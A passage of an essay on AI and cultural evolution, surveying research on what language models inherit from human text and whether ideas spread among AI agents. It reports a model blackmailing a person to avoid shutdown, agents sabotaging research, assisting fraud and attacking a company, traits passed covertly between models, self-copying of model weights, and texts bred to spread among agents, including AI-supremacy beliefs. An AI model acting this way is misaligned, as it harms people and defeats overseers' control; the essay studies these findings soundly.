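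The essay explains well what the agents depend on, but it is less clear what an agent could do that would count against the essay's view. If solving an open problem means recombining what others have written, then so does much of human mathematics, as Shalizi and Farrell's own picture of the mathematician implies. The 2025 article made a riskier claim, that models lack the human ability to revise ideas in light of evidence. An agent that reads Lean's error message and repairs its proof does something like this, even if Lean determines whether the proof is correct and the agent forgets the episode afterwards. The remaining difference between agents and human mathematicians is mostly in who chooses the problem.

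Shalizi and Farrell also use stories to explain how agents go wrong. When a version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail people in a test, Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent had apparently stopped after realising what it was part of. It rejoined when another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell interpret the message as moving the agent from one familiar plot to another.

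That episode is also relevant to Blackmore's view, because one agent's words changed what another agent did with no person in between. But the second agent obeyed a single order, which is not yet selection among rival messages.

Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, now combines the two views. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, call AI both a mirror and an engine of culture. As a mirror, it lets researchers measure patterns in what people have written. As an engine, it adds to those patterns and may bring evolutionary dynamics that human culture has never had. They admit that the two ideas are in tension, and compare the problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle: the more closely a model captures a culture, the more people use it, and the more it changes what it was supposed to predict. The analogy is loose, but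 pollsters face a milder version of the same problem when people read a poll and change their vote.

### Dennett on tools and counterfeit people

Dennett's statements about AI fall between these positions. At the end of his 2017 book, he wanted people to treat AI systems as tools, not colleagues. According to The Economist's review of the book, *How humans became intelligent*, he expected computers to become steadily more competent. He doubted that they would soon comprehend anything, because they lacked the autonomy and the social practices in which human comprehension develops. He worried that people would overestimate their machines, rely on them too much, and let the institutions that sustain human understanding decay.

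In May 2023 Dennett published "The Problem With Counterfeit People" in The Atlantic. He argued that people can hardly help treating something that talks sensibly as a person, so a program that passes for human can exploit their trust. He compared such programs to forged banknotes. He said governments should punish both those who make counterfeit people and those who pass them on, and developers should build in the equivalent of a watermark.

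The AI agents of 2026 make several of these claims harder to defend. They plan over many steps, act on the results and send one another messages, so they have at least some of the autonomy and social life that Dennett thought computers lacked. He could still say that a correct proof shows only competence without comprehension. But he believed that comprehension comes in degrees and that children use words before they understand them, so it is hard to set a threshold that a language model clearly fails to meet. Neither "tool" nor "colleague" is a good word for an agent that attacks an outside company during a security test.

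Watermarks have a practical weakness too. Brinkmann and colleagues expected human and machine writing to become thoroughly mixed despite watermarks, and cited an estimate that people on crowdsourcing sites were already using machines for many supposedly human texts. Dennett's proposal is easier to apply to a program that impersonates someone's nephew than to a paragraph that a person and a program wrote together. His fear of over-reliance doesn't depend on whether machines comprehend, so their progress hasn't weakened it.

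### Three questions

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Farrell and colleagues argue that models aren't agents, but Blackmore's third replicator doesn't require any. Chain letters spread without having minds, and notes in a shared folder could too. Print was a cultural technology, and it also changed which ideas survived. The views part over three questions that researchers can test:

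1. **What do models inherit from human culture?** If AI is a store of what people know, its output should mostly reflect what people wrote, including their prejudices and the stories they like to tell. For a separate line of selection, models would also need tendencies of their own that alter what they pass on.
2. **Do ideas evolve among AI agents?** Blackmore's view requires some items to spread from agent to agent because of their own features, over many rounds, without people choosing them. If the cultural technology view is the whole story, agents left to themselves should mainly reshuffle what they learned from people, or run down.
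3. **Do people take up what machines produce?** Something that machines invent could die out as soon as people stop asking for it, or people could learn it, teach it to one another and keep it after the machine has gone. Professional Go players seem to have done some of this after AlphaGo. Sahoo's fear adds a further test, which is whether people keep things that they would reject if they thought about them.

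## What language models inherit from the culture they are trained on

A language model that continues "For the sake of" with "auld lang syne" got those words from people who sang the line and typed it into web pages. The line passed through several steps between the singers and the model, and people copied or selected something in only some of them.

### From singers to training text

People write down some of what they hear, repost some of what others write, and let the rest disappear. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, use this selection to explain how a model could favor the same kinds of stories people do. A model learns from text that people kept and repeated partly because it was about threats, so it could favor such text without having ancestors who survived by noticing threats.

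Next, a company copies web pages, books and other text, about 45 terabytes of it for the model that Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested. The copies are exact, but they leave out whatever people never wrote down, such as a boatbuilder's feel for the curve of a hull.

Developers then filter the text with programs that typically discard pages that look like spam or gibberish and remove duplicates. Removing duplicates undoes some of the earlier selection. If people have posted the same chain letter on 9,000 pages, only one copy may be left. But 9,000 retellings of a rumour in different words can all get through, because the programs look for exact or nearly exact repetition. Ideas that people reword should therefore keep more of their numerical advantage than ideas that people copy word for word.

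### Learning to predict

During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with what comes next, and adjusts its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine the model's predictions. The model can reproduce some passages that appeared many times in its training text, but it stores no copy of most of that text.

If 60% of the pages that quote the song use the new wording, and the model gives that wording a probability of q, its average penalty is

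−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.6. An ideal predictor would therefore reproduce the proportions in its training text without favouring the majority. Real models do favour common patterns to some extent, because rare ones get few adjustments and the model learns them less well.

Common wordings can become even more common when the model writes. Its operator can set a "temperature" that controls how often it picks less likely words. At a temperature of 1, a wording with a probability of 60% appears 60% of the time. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results, so if the only alternative has a probability of 40%, the first wording appears 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the time. This increase is a conformist bias in Boyd and Richerson's strict sense.

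### Breeding a better model

Developers next train the model on judgements of its answers. This resembles methodical selection, since they know what they want and favour answers that come closer to it. Anthropic has written its standard down in a document it calls a constitution.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training a model on selected good examples can have only a modest effect on its behaviour. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time. The researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar temptations, had a language model filter out transcripts in which the assistant gave in, and trained Claude on about 10,000 that passed. The rate fell to 15%.

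The rate fell to about 3% when they also told the model to think about its ethical obligations while writing the examples, then removed these instructions before training. In another set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on these lowered the rate to about 1% if Claude had first rewritten the advice to fit the constitution, but only to 19% if it hadn't. Improving the examples worked much better than picking the best of what the model already produced, and it is closer to Dennett's fourth kind of selection, genetic engineering, than to breeding.

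A more basic problem with the comparison to breeding is that a breeder chooses which of many pigeons reproduce, while training adjusts a single model. Instead of reproducing, a highly rated answer shifts the model's parameters so that similar answers become more likely, which can also change how the model answers questions that nobody has judged. A badly rated answer can shift the parameters to make similar answers less likely, whereas a rejected pigeon contributes nothing to the next generation.

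An idealised version of this training multiplies each possible answer's probability by a factor that depends on its rating, then rescales the probabilities, as in the formula for "Auld Lang Syne". But these are probabilities inside one model, and there are no rival copies to count. A developer who trains several versions and builds the next model from the best of them comes closer to what Darwin's breeders did.

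### Do models like the stories we like?

In a transmission chain of language models, the model at each step receives the text from the previous step. The model stays the same throughout, so any steady change in the text comes from the model's tendencies and instructions.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT with stories from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each story, then to shorten the result twice more, and ran five of these chains per experiment. In a story about a girl flying to Australia, ChatGPT kept more of the bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. In the same story, a man took an old woman's bag, and it was unclear whether he was helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly made him a thief.

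ChatGPT also preferred details that fitted gender stereotypes, and the preferences varied a great deal in size:

| What ChatGPT kept more of | Advantage in share retained (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical over non-stereotypical details | 6 |
| Negative over positive events | 12 |
| Social over non-social information | 32 |
| Threats over other product information | 52 |

People had shown the same preferences, but with gender stereotypes the pattern differed. People at first kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotypes and only later favoured those that fitted, whereas ChatGPT favoured the details that fitted from the first summary. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory methods, takes the ChatGPT results as a sign that the biases psychologists find in the laboratory also shape culture outside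 it, since the model learned from the internet. This inference is reasonable, but people had also rated ChatGPT's answers during its later training, and their ratings may have contributed to the results.

Much newer models may behave differently. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3 Flash, asking it at each step to pass on the important parts of a message to the next AI agent. In one study the messages were social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each written to express a different emotion. At the end of each chain, they asked Gemini to share the message with a human reader. A language model judged which emotion each text mainly expressed, with 100 chains per emotion:

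| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After the version for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Most of the disgusted posts had become hopeful. The angry and anxious ones became milder but remained recognisable, but when Gemini wrote for a human reader, it made more than half of the anxious posts hopeful.

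This result may be compatible with the 2023 finding, because the two experiments measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated a post's tone, and a calm account can still include every death. Giving the 2023 stories to current models would be an easy way to test whether the old preferences have lasted. The sudden cheerfulness towards human readers looks more like a product of later training than of the culture. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model has learned to equate "helpful" with "positive".

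### Measuring an attractor

Sperber's attractors are easier to measure in models than in people, because researchers can run as many chains as they like. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps, using six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts, with five runs of each combination. The three tasks were to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured how rude, how positive, how hard to read and how long each text was.

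For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its starting value:

final = I + s × start

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings the prediction to I / (1 − s). They call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. For example, if I is 80 words and s is 0.2, a 50-word text grows to 90 words over one chain and a 300-word text shrinks to 140. With more repetitions, both would approach 100 words. The attractor's strength is 0.8.

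They found such a point for every combination. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. Rudeness disappeared fastest. On average, GPT-3.5's texts got shorter and GPT-4o-mini's got longer. A single reply didn't always show how a model's texts would compare after many steps. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic.

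If the final texts were scattered at random, with no relation to where they started, s would be 0 and the strength measure would wrongly indicate an attractor of full strength. Under some conditions, the two Llama models' texts ended up in two clusters, one more positive than the other, so a single attractor position between the clusters would describe few of the texts.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. This training moved the attractors towards shorter texts that were harder to read. It also strengthened the pull away from rudeness, but hardly changed the level of rudeness at which the texts settled. The researchers suggest that developers may already have removed much of the rude material from the initial training text. If so, the models' politeness comes more from this filtering than from how people write online.

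These models are now old, but Ghafouri and Ferrara also found attractors with Gemini. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to dogmatic. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts' average scores were 4.8 points apart at first. After 100 steps, the scores were 0.6 points apart and close to 4.4. Gemini had made the tentative texts more confident and the dogmatic ones less so.

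A news article about library repairs lost about two-thirds of its 26 marked details, mostly in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but qualifications such as "likely to increase" typically disappeared within a step or two.

Another of their studies comes closer to the competition for limited room that Dennett describes. They put four arguments about a public dispute into one text. Based on earlier research on what persuades people, they expected two of the arguments to be strong and two to be weak. After 100 steps, the strong arguments kept 25% of their key content and the weak ones 14%. The difference mostly disappeared when each argument was in a text of its own. Arguments for and against the proposals did about equally well. The study used only eight arguments, too few to show that competition generally hurts weak arguments more.

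### Shared mistakes

A model can share a human bias without having inherited it, just as two students can give the same wrong answer because the question misled them both. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models' forecasting errors with errors that people made before ChatGPT existed, so those people couldn't have learned theirs from it. The two patterns matched closely, with a correlation of 0.87, and the paper concludes that the models learned their errors from people. But events that surprised both people and models would produce some of this agreement even without inheritance.

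People often accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion, as in "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models make similar errors, though nobody built any specifically human mechanism into them. The paper suggests that models may have copied these errors directly from human writing, and that people may pick up some of theirs from other people in the same way.

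Models also have biases with no obvious human source. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites evidence that models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. It also cites experiments in which models came to favour some invented social groups over others, although the candidates from each group were equally good. The models could not have learned these particular prejudices from human authors, because the groups had only just been invented, but they might have picked up a more general habit of judging people by their group.

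### A taste for cats in a list of numbers

Readers can see a stereotype in a story, but one model can also pass a trait to another through text that never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of the method. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They train a "student" model on the teacher's numbers alone. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

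The trait generally passes only if both models start from the same base model, the network that prediction training produces before any later adjustments. The numbers therefore seem to carry slight patterns that affect only a network built in nearly the same way, rather than a hidden message about cats that any reader could learn.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't say exactly how it adjusts them, so the 2026 paper studies models whose parameters are public. It attributes the effect to LoRA, an efficient form of training that leaves the original parameters alone and adjusts a small addition to them.

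A preference for cats that spreads this way passes Sperber's test for copying better than many human examples do. The student could have come to prefer any animal, and the information that picked out cats came from the teacher's numbers. A laugh that sets off another laugh supplies far less information. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) counts ideas spread by subliminal learning as self-propagating ideas in AI systems, but distinguishes this kind of spread from open persuasion.

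It is still a poor example of a meme. Nobody can repeat it to a friend, and it passes only between closely related models, which makes it more like a gene. It also fails the strict definition of a replicator, because a love of cats doesn't make anyone more likely to train a model on those numbers. If a developer uses them because they make good arithmetic exercises, the new model picks up the love of cats too, just as people who imitate a successful hunter may also copy his haircut. A trait could meet the definition if it made a model's output more attractive as training text.

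### How rare words disappear

Information can also be lost when each model learns from the previous model's output, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called *model collapse*. According to Perez and colleagues' summary of research on such series of models, the models sometimes converge on the most likely outputs while rare ones disappear.

Chance alone can cause this, much as it removes most new items in the neutral model. Suppose that one text in 1,000 uses the word "sparrowgrass". Each model learns the frequencies in its training text perfectly and writes 1,000 texts, and the next model is trained only on those. The chance that none of the first 1,000 contains the word is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. The chance that the word has vanished rises to about 73% after five models and about 84% after ten. Once it has gone, no later model in this series can bring it back, because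 the word is no longer in the training text. A low temperature would speed up the loss by making rare words rarer.

If half of each model's 1,000 training texts are fresh samples of the original human writing, the word will still be missing from about 42% of the training sets in the long run, but the human texts will keep bringing it back. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that real models avoid much of the damage when developers add machine-written text to the human data instead of replacing it. The human data can preserve only what people wrote and the filters let through, so words from a language with few writers remain most at risk.

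People simplify what they learn in a similar way. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which people learned a small invented language from one another's output. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it. But a child learning English hears many different speakers, which helps preserve words that individual speakers have forgotten.

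### Stories about AI

One of the tests that Kutasov and colleagues used is a fictional scenario in which a model acts as a company's AI agent with instructions to serve American interests. The model reads emails showing that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Claude's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, some other part of its training might have had bad side effects, or its safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so when Claude had to act as an agent, it relied on what prediction training had taught it to expect. It treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an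 AI character might. They write that Claude "most likely" learned what such characters do from science fiction.

Some of their evidence supports this. In one test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the training had improved one character more than AI characters in general. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, adds that more of the old kind of safety training reduced the misbehaviour only slightly.

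They also had a model write fiction in which an AI behaves well, and trained Claude on it along with documents about the constitution. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described only ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on the documents alone.

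This shows that stories can change how a model behaves, but not where the blackmail came from, since a remedy can work without removing the original cause. A more direct test would be to remove stories about hostile AI from the training text and see whether the blackmail stops. Claude could also have learned the plot from thrillers about human blackmailers, or from essays warning about AI. Anthropic blamed internet text more firmly in a post on X quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, but even that post begins "We believe". On 3 October 2026 Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented the science fiction explanation as proven.

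If the explanation is right, it fits Dennett's account well. Novelists wrote about dangerous machines because danger makes a good plot, and readers passed those books on more than they would have passed on stories about reliable ones. The same feature then affected how language models behave, although the novelists did not intend this and most of the stories were written before anyone had such models in mind.

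In *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics*, Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon (2025) liken a language model to DNA because it stores compressed patterns from human culture. They argue that these patterns become meaningful only when people reinterpret them. This claim fits a chatbot's poem fairly well, but the blackmail case counts against it. An agent that sends a blackmail email has acted on the pattern before anyone reads it, whatever the email means to the agent.

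Anthropic reports that later versions of Claude hardly ever blackmail anyone in this test, but some of them may have been trained on descriptions of it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Fiction is a less obvious source for these failures, since court records and newspapers also describe fraud.

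## Whether ideas evolve among AI agents

If thousands of agents exchange messages all day, some phrases will become common among them. That alone tells us very little, because every agent that runs on the same model may be inclined to write the phrase anyway, or an operator may have put it into all their instructions. To conclude that ideas evolve by selection among agents, we need a yes to three questions:

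1. Do the items vary, with new versions appearing as agents pass them on?
2. Do agents copy them from one another, so that what one agent writes depends on what another wrote before?
3. Do some versions spread further because of their own features, without a person choosing the winners?

The first two questions and most of the third follow Dennett's conditions. The clause about people comes from Blackmore, whose third replicator requires machines to do the selecting. A person can also select indirectly. A researcher who writes a program that keeps the highest-scoring texts has decided what counts as success, even if she never reads them.

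### Copying a model and copying an idea

An idea can pass between two agents without changing the models they run on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) examines a different process, in which the model itself is copied. An agent with access to the file that holds its model's parameters could copy the file and start a second model. The copy would have everything the first model learned. But models that reproduce this way do not evolve, because exact copying produces no variation.

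Hintze therefore built very small models that reproduce less exactly. Each one writes a short computer program, and that program trains a new model to write the same program. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 programs were perfect copies, and all the errors in the others were fatal. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one copy "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of that model's offspring inherited the mistake.

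In further experiments, selection improved such models. Selection also tends to favour accurate copying, and Hintze notes that a language model, unlike an organism, could eliminate its copying errors and so stop evolving. Blackmore expects the exactness of digital copying to help evolution, but beyond a certain point greater accuracy would hinder it. This is still a remote prospect for large models, because training a successor costs far too much for an agent to do it unaided.

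### Agreeing on a name

A name is about the simplest thing agents can pick up from one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a game in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents could see only their own last five games and had no information that they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, all the agents in a group were using the same letter by round 15, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

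Agreement alone is not evidence of selection. If agents repeat whatever just worked, they will settle on one letter even if all the letters are equally good, as the mathematical model behind the game predicts. But Ashery and colleagues ran the game many times, much as the Music Lab ran several worlds with the same songs, and the agents settled on some letters more often than others.

Part of this came from preferences the agents already had. Given the whole alphabet, they always settled on "A", which single agents also favoured. In the two-letter games, however, agents that showed no preference in their first game had developed one by their third. For example, an agent chose "M" 85% of the time after one pair of results, but chose "Q" only 45% of the time after the same results with the letters swapped. Testing one agent with no history would not have revealed which letter the group would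 favour.

The letters spread from agent to agent, partly because of which letters they were, and no person picked the winner. But they don't meet evolution's requirement for new variation, because the researchers supplied every letter and the agents never invented one. As a result, changes could not accumulate.

### Ideas that tell agents to pass them on

In *Mind Viruses*, published in August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas with more content. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent who adopts it to pass it on. In their first set-up, six agents shared a programming project for 30 turns each. Five of them could write files, send private messages and keep a memory file. The sixth began with instructions to hold a conviction and spread it, and could only send messages. At the end, a language model read the agents' memory files, and the researchers counted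 an agent as converted only if its file clearly argued for the conviction.

Two of the convictions, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless. The harmful ones were that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people. The harmless ideas spread among agents running on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the harmful ones generally spread only among the Gemini agents. In a wider comparison, agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 also adopted the belief that AI should dominate people, but those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

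Conversion could change what the agents did. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, they began designing software to interpret whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email.

But much of this was due to one persistent sender. Adoption was low when the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to convert the others. The second set-up removed the persistent sender. Two agents exchanged messages, and then the software erased the conversation. The newly converted agent kept only its files when it met the next agent, so any idea not written in them was lost.

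Where an agent saved a text also affected how often the agent passed it on. Each agent had a file that the software added to its instructions every time the agent started. In tests with texts that asked agents to carry out an action, agents that saved the text in this file passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. An idea keeps spreading only if each carrier converts more than one other agent on average, which takes about two meetings per carrier at a rate of 55% and about six at 17%.

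Convictions were hard to preserve as agents passed texts to one another over many meetings. A text about American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. An appeal for AI rights lost its references to rights but kept a custom in which agents acknowledge one another. Agents passed these texts along just as readily after the original idea had disappeared.

This looks like the rebuilding that Sperber describes, with each agent moving the idea towards a version it accepts more readily. But other texts kept their content over ten meetings, mainly because agents copied them word for word. So even agents running on the same model can copy one text and rebuild another.

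### What stopped them

Agents with a task were less likely to spread an idea, often because they focused on the task and forgot about the idea. They were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network than when another agent simply wrote to them.

Stronger models were often, but not always, more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread even a text that the researchers had placed in its instructions, and warned the other agent about it. GPT-5.4 ignored AI supremacy in the first set-up but passed on requests for action about as readily as Claude Haiku 4.5.

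The most effective defence was a short warning in an agent's instructions about self-spreading ideas, which stopped nearly all transmission. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to breed texts that would get past it. They tested more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got further than the first new agent. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its files. The warning is a filter in Dennett's sense. It may work so well because these texts openly ask agents to pass them on, and it might not stop an idea that spread less openly.

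### Who did the selecting

Papadopoulos and colleagues produced their texts with an algorithm rather than finding them already circulating among agents. A language model wrote variants, and the program tested how well each one spread and used the best as parents of the next batch. This is artificial selection, since the researchers set the goal and the program chose the winners. The results show that some texts can spread among agents, but not that such texts would arise without deliberate selection.

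The successful texts had an odd style. They talked about consciousness and surviving the loss of memory, and often addressed agents as nodes in a network. One might suppose that selection had favoured these themes because they spread well. To check, the researchers compared the bred texts with new ones that the same model wrote without any breeding:

| Theme | Newly written texts | Texts after breeding |
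|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Official-sounding protocols | 85% | 93% |
| Agents as nodes in a network | 86% | 79% |
| Resonance, echoes and the like | 29% | 22% |
| A coming unity | 50% | 14% |

The first four themes were about as common before breeding as after it, so most of the style came from the model that wrote the texts. Some also came from the researchers' request. When they removed wording that hinted at persistence and memory loss, the share of new texts about consciousness or persistence fell to 53%. Most other models they tried produced similar themes, though Llama 3.3 mostly didn't.

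Removing the themes made the harmful convictions spread less well on average, with exceptions, so the style seems to help them spread somewhat. But the style is better described as an attractor for language models than as something that evolved among the agents. The models may have picked it up from science fiction, but nobody has traced its origin.

Another experiment comes much closer to natural selection. The researchers passed four of the action texts through 20 successive meetings, with 20 pairs of agents at each step, and this time no algorithm rewrote the texts. Only agents that adopted a text went on to meet new agents. They usually copied the text exactly but sometimes changed it. Some credited the agent that had introduced it, added a growing list of every agent that had carried it, or softened an order into a suggestion.

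Altered versions of two of the texts became established, while alterations to the other two soon died out. The researchers then tested surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, and some versions of the first two texts spread better than the originals.

This is the best case so far for answering yes to all three questions. The agents produced the variation and did the copying, and a version's success depended on whether the next agent adopted it. But the conditions were very favourable. The researchers arranged every meeting, deleted all other files between meetings, and started with texts they had already bred to spread.

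Fifty meetings is also too few to measure a version's success rate precisely. If the true rate is 50%, luck will typically shift the measured rate by about seven percentage points, and the luckiest of several versions will look better than it is. Running the chains again from the beginning would show whether the same kinds of change win each time, as they should if selection is at work.

### Whether improvements build up

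A text can get better at spreading without becoming more useful. Researchers have also tried to get agents to improve on one another's work, as people did with boats and fishhooks.

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had four small models write solutions to maths problems and check one another's work. A solution could enter their shared memory only if every other model accepted it, and the models also ranked the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity. After 1,024 solutions had accumulated, the models trained on them. Over repeated rounds, the models' average scores on four reasoning tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points.

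The average score across all four models rose from 41.5% to 54.8% with the checks in place. It ended at 37.8% when the checks were removed, so the models would then have done better not learning from one another.

Here too, solutions vary, agents copy them, and correct, clear ones do best. But Zhuang designed the rule that every model must agree, and chose a subject in which answers are right or wrong. The models checked solutions against Zhuang's standard, so this is methodical selection carried out by machines. It would be harder to set up for subjects in which the checkers share a mistaken belief.

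Liu (2026) got less encouraging results in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, which used 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth agent, the chain had reached about the level of the single agent after four games.

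The notes were long enough to hold the rules, since an agent that received a well-written note of that length nearly always won. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, which kept dropping evidence before anyone knew it was important. On the games where the loss was largest, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of it when each note's writer could look back at the full record of earlier games.

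Liu changed the starting situation every time, so repeating an earlier winner's moves hardly ever worked and only a general rule was useful. The students who improved the rolling wheel, by contrast, could reuse the previous person's arrangements, and they passed on something they hadn't understood. So although Liu's title sounds like a denial of competence without comprehension, agents might still preserve a recipe that works everywhere, like the ash in the fern flour, without knowing why it works.

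### Norms that pay

Researchers have also studied whether agents pass on ways of treating others. Liu mentions that Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used chains of language models to study how cooperation evolves. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines whether agents would keep providing for people if their principles could evolve.

Chassang's agents are farmers who grow barley or hops and trade with one another to make beer. Each farmer decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in new farms, following a short list of written principles that it revises after every round. Farmers who give away less can expand more, and each new farm inherits its owner's principles.

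When every farmer started out generous, generosity soon disappeared. It lasted longer if the farmers' principles also included refusing to trade with those who gave nothing. It lasted longest among farmers who were generous and strict only when enough others were too, since a strict farmer surrounded by selfish ones has almost no one to trade with.

The agents wrote the new versions of the principles, and nobody chose which versions won. But Chassang's program did the copying, and the rules of the game penalized generosity. The simulation is useful for comparing norms under that pressure. Real agents face the same pressure only if giving people what they want makes them less likely to spread. At present it mostly makes them more likely to spread, because companies run more copies of agents that customers like.

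### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, published manifestos against humanity and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Many people took this as a sign that machines were developing a culture.

People had a large part in what the agents did on Moltbook. A person sets up each agent and usually writes the files that describe its personality and interests. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a programmable persona. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and the news site 404 Media found that a person could also post directly as any agent.

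Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate from the timing of posts how often people intervened. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post breaks the rhythm. Li could classify 9,838 agents with at least five posts:

| Timing of posts | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
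|---|---|---|
| Regular | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| In between | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Irregular | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

None of the six themes that had attracted wide attention, including Crustafarianism and the claims of consciousness, started with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is weak evidence about any one agent, which might post irregularly because its computer was off. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. But the paper contradicts itself about whether the irregular or the regular agents came back first. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, though the evidence about human accounts supports the general conclusion.

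Some of what looked like the agents' own slang also came from Moltbook itself. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), an analysis of the platform's first three and a half days, singled out the phrase "my human" as having no parallel on ordinary social media. Li found the same phrase in the instructions that Moltbook gave to agents, so its frequency is no evidence that agents learned it from one another.

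*Form Without Function* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the whole site. When Moltbook imposed new hard limits on agents, their posting volume, voting and spam levels changed overnight. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, and the paper attributes these to the underlying models. Neither explanation involves agents learning from one another.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for such learning directly. They searched Moltbook posts up to mid-March 2026 and found about 2,000 that seemed designed to spread themselves. The most prominent was a request that agents post in a certain forum and repeat the request. Some agents did, but most of the messages came from seven accounts that posted in step. When those seven stopped, the others soon stopped too, so agents were not copying the request often enough to keep it going.

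Crustafarianism continued for a little while after its main promoter slowed down, although people who found it funny may have helped keep it going. The researchers also built a private imitation of Moltbook and tried to breed posts that would spread on it. Posts alone never carried an idea past the first new agent, because agents distrusted them and mixed in material from other posts whenever they reposted. All of this concerns Moltbook's first weeks, and agents with better memories might behave differently.

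### The message board of July 2026

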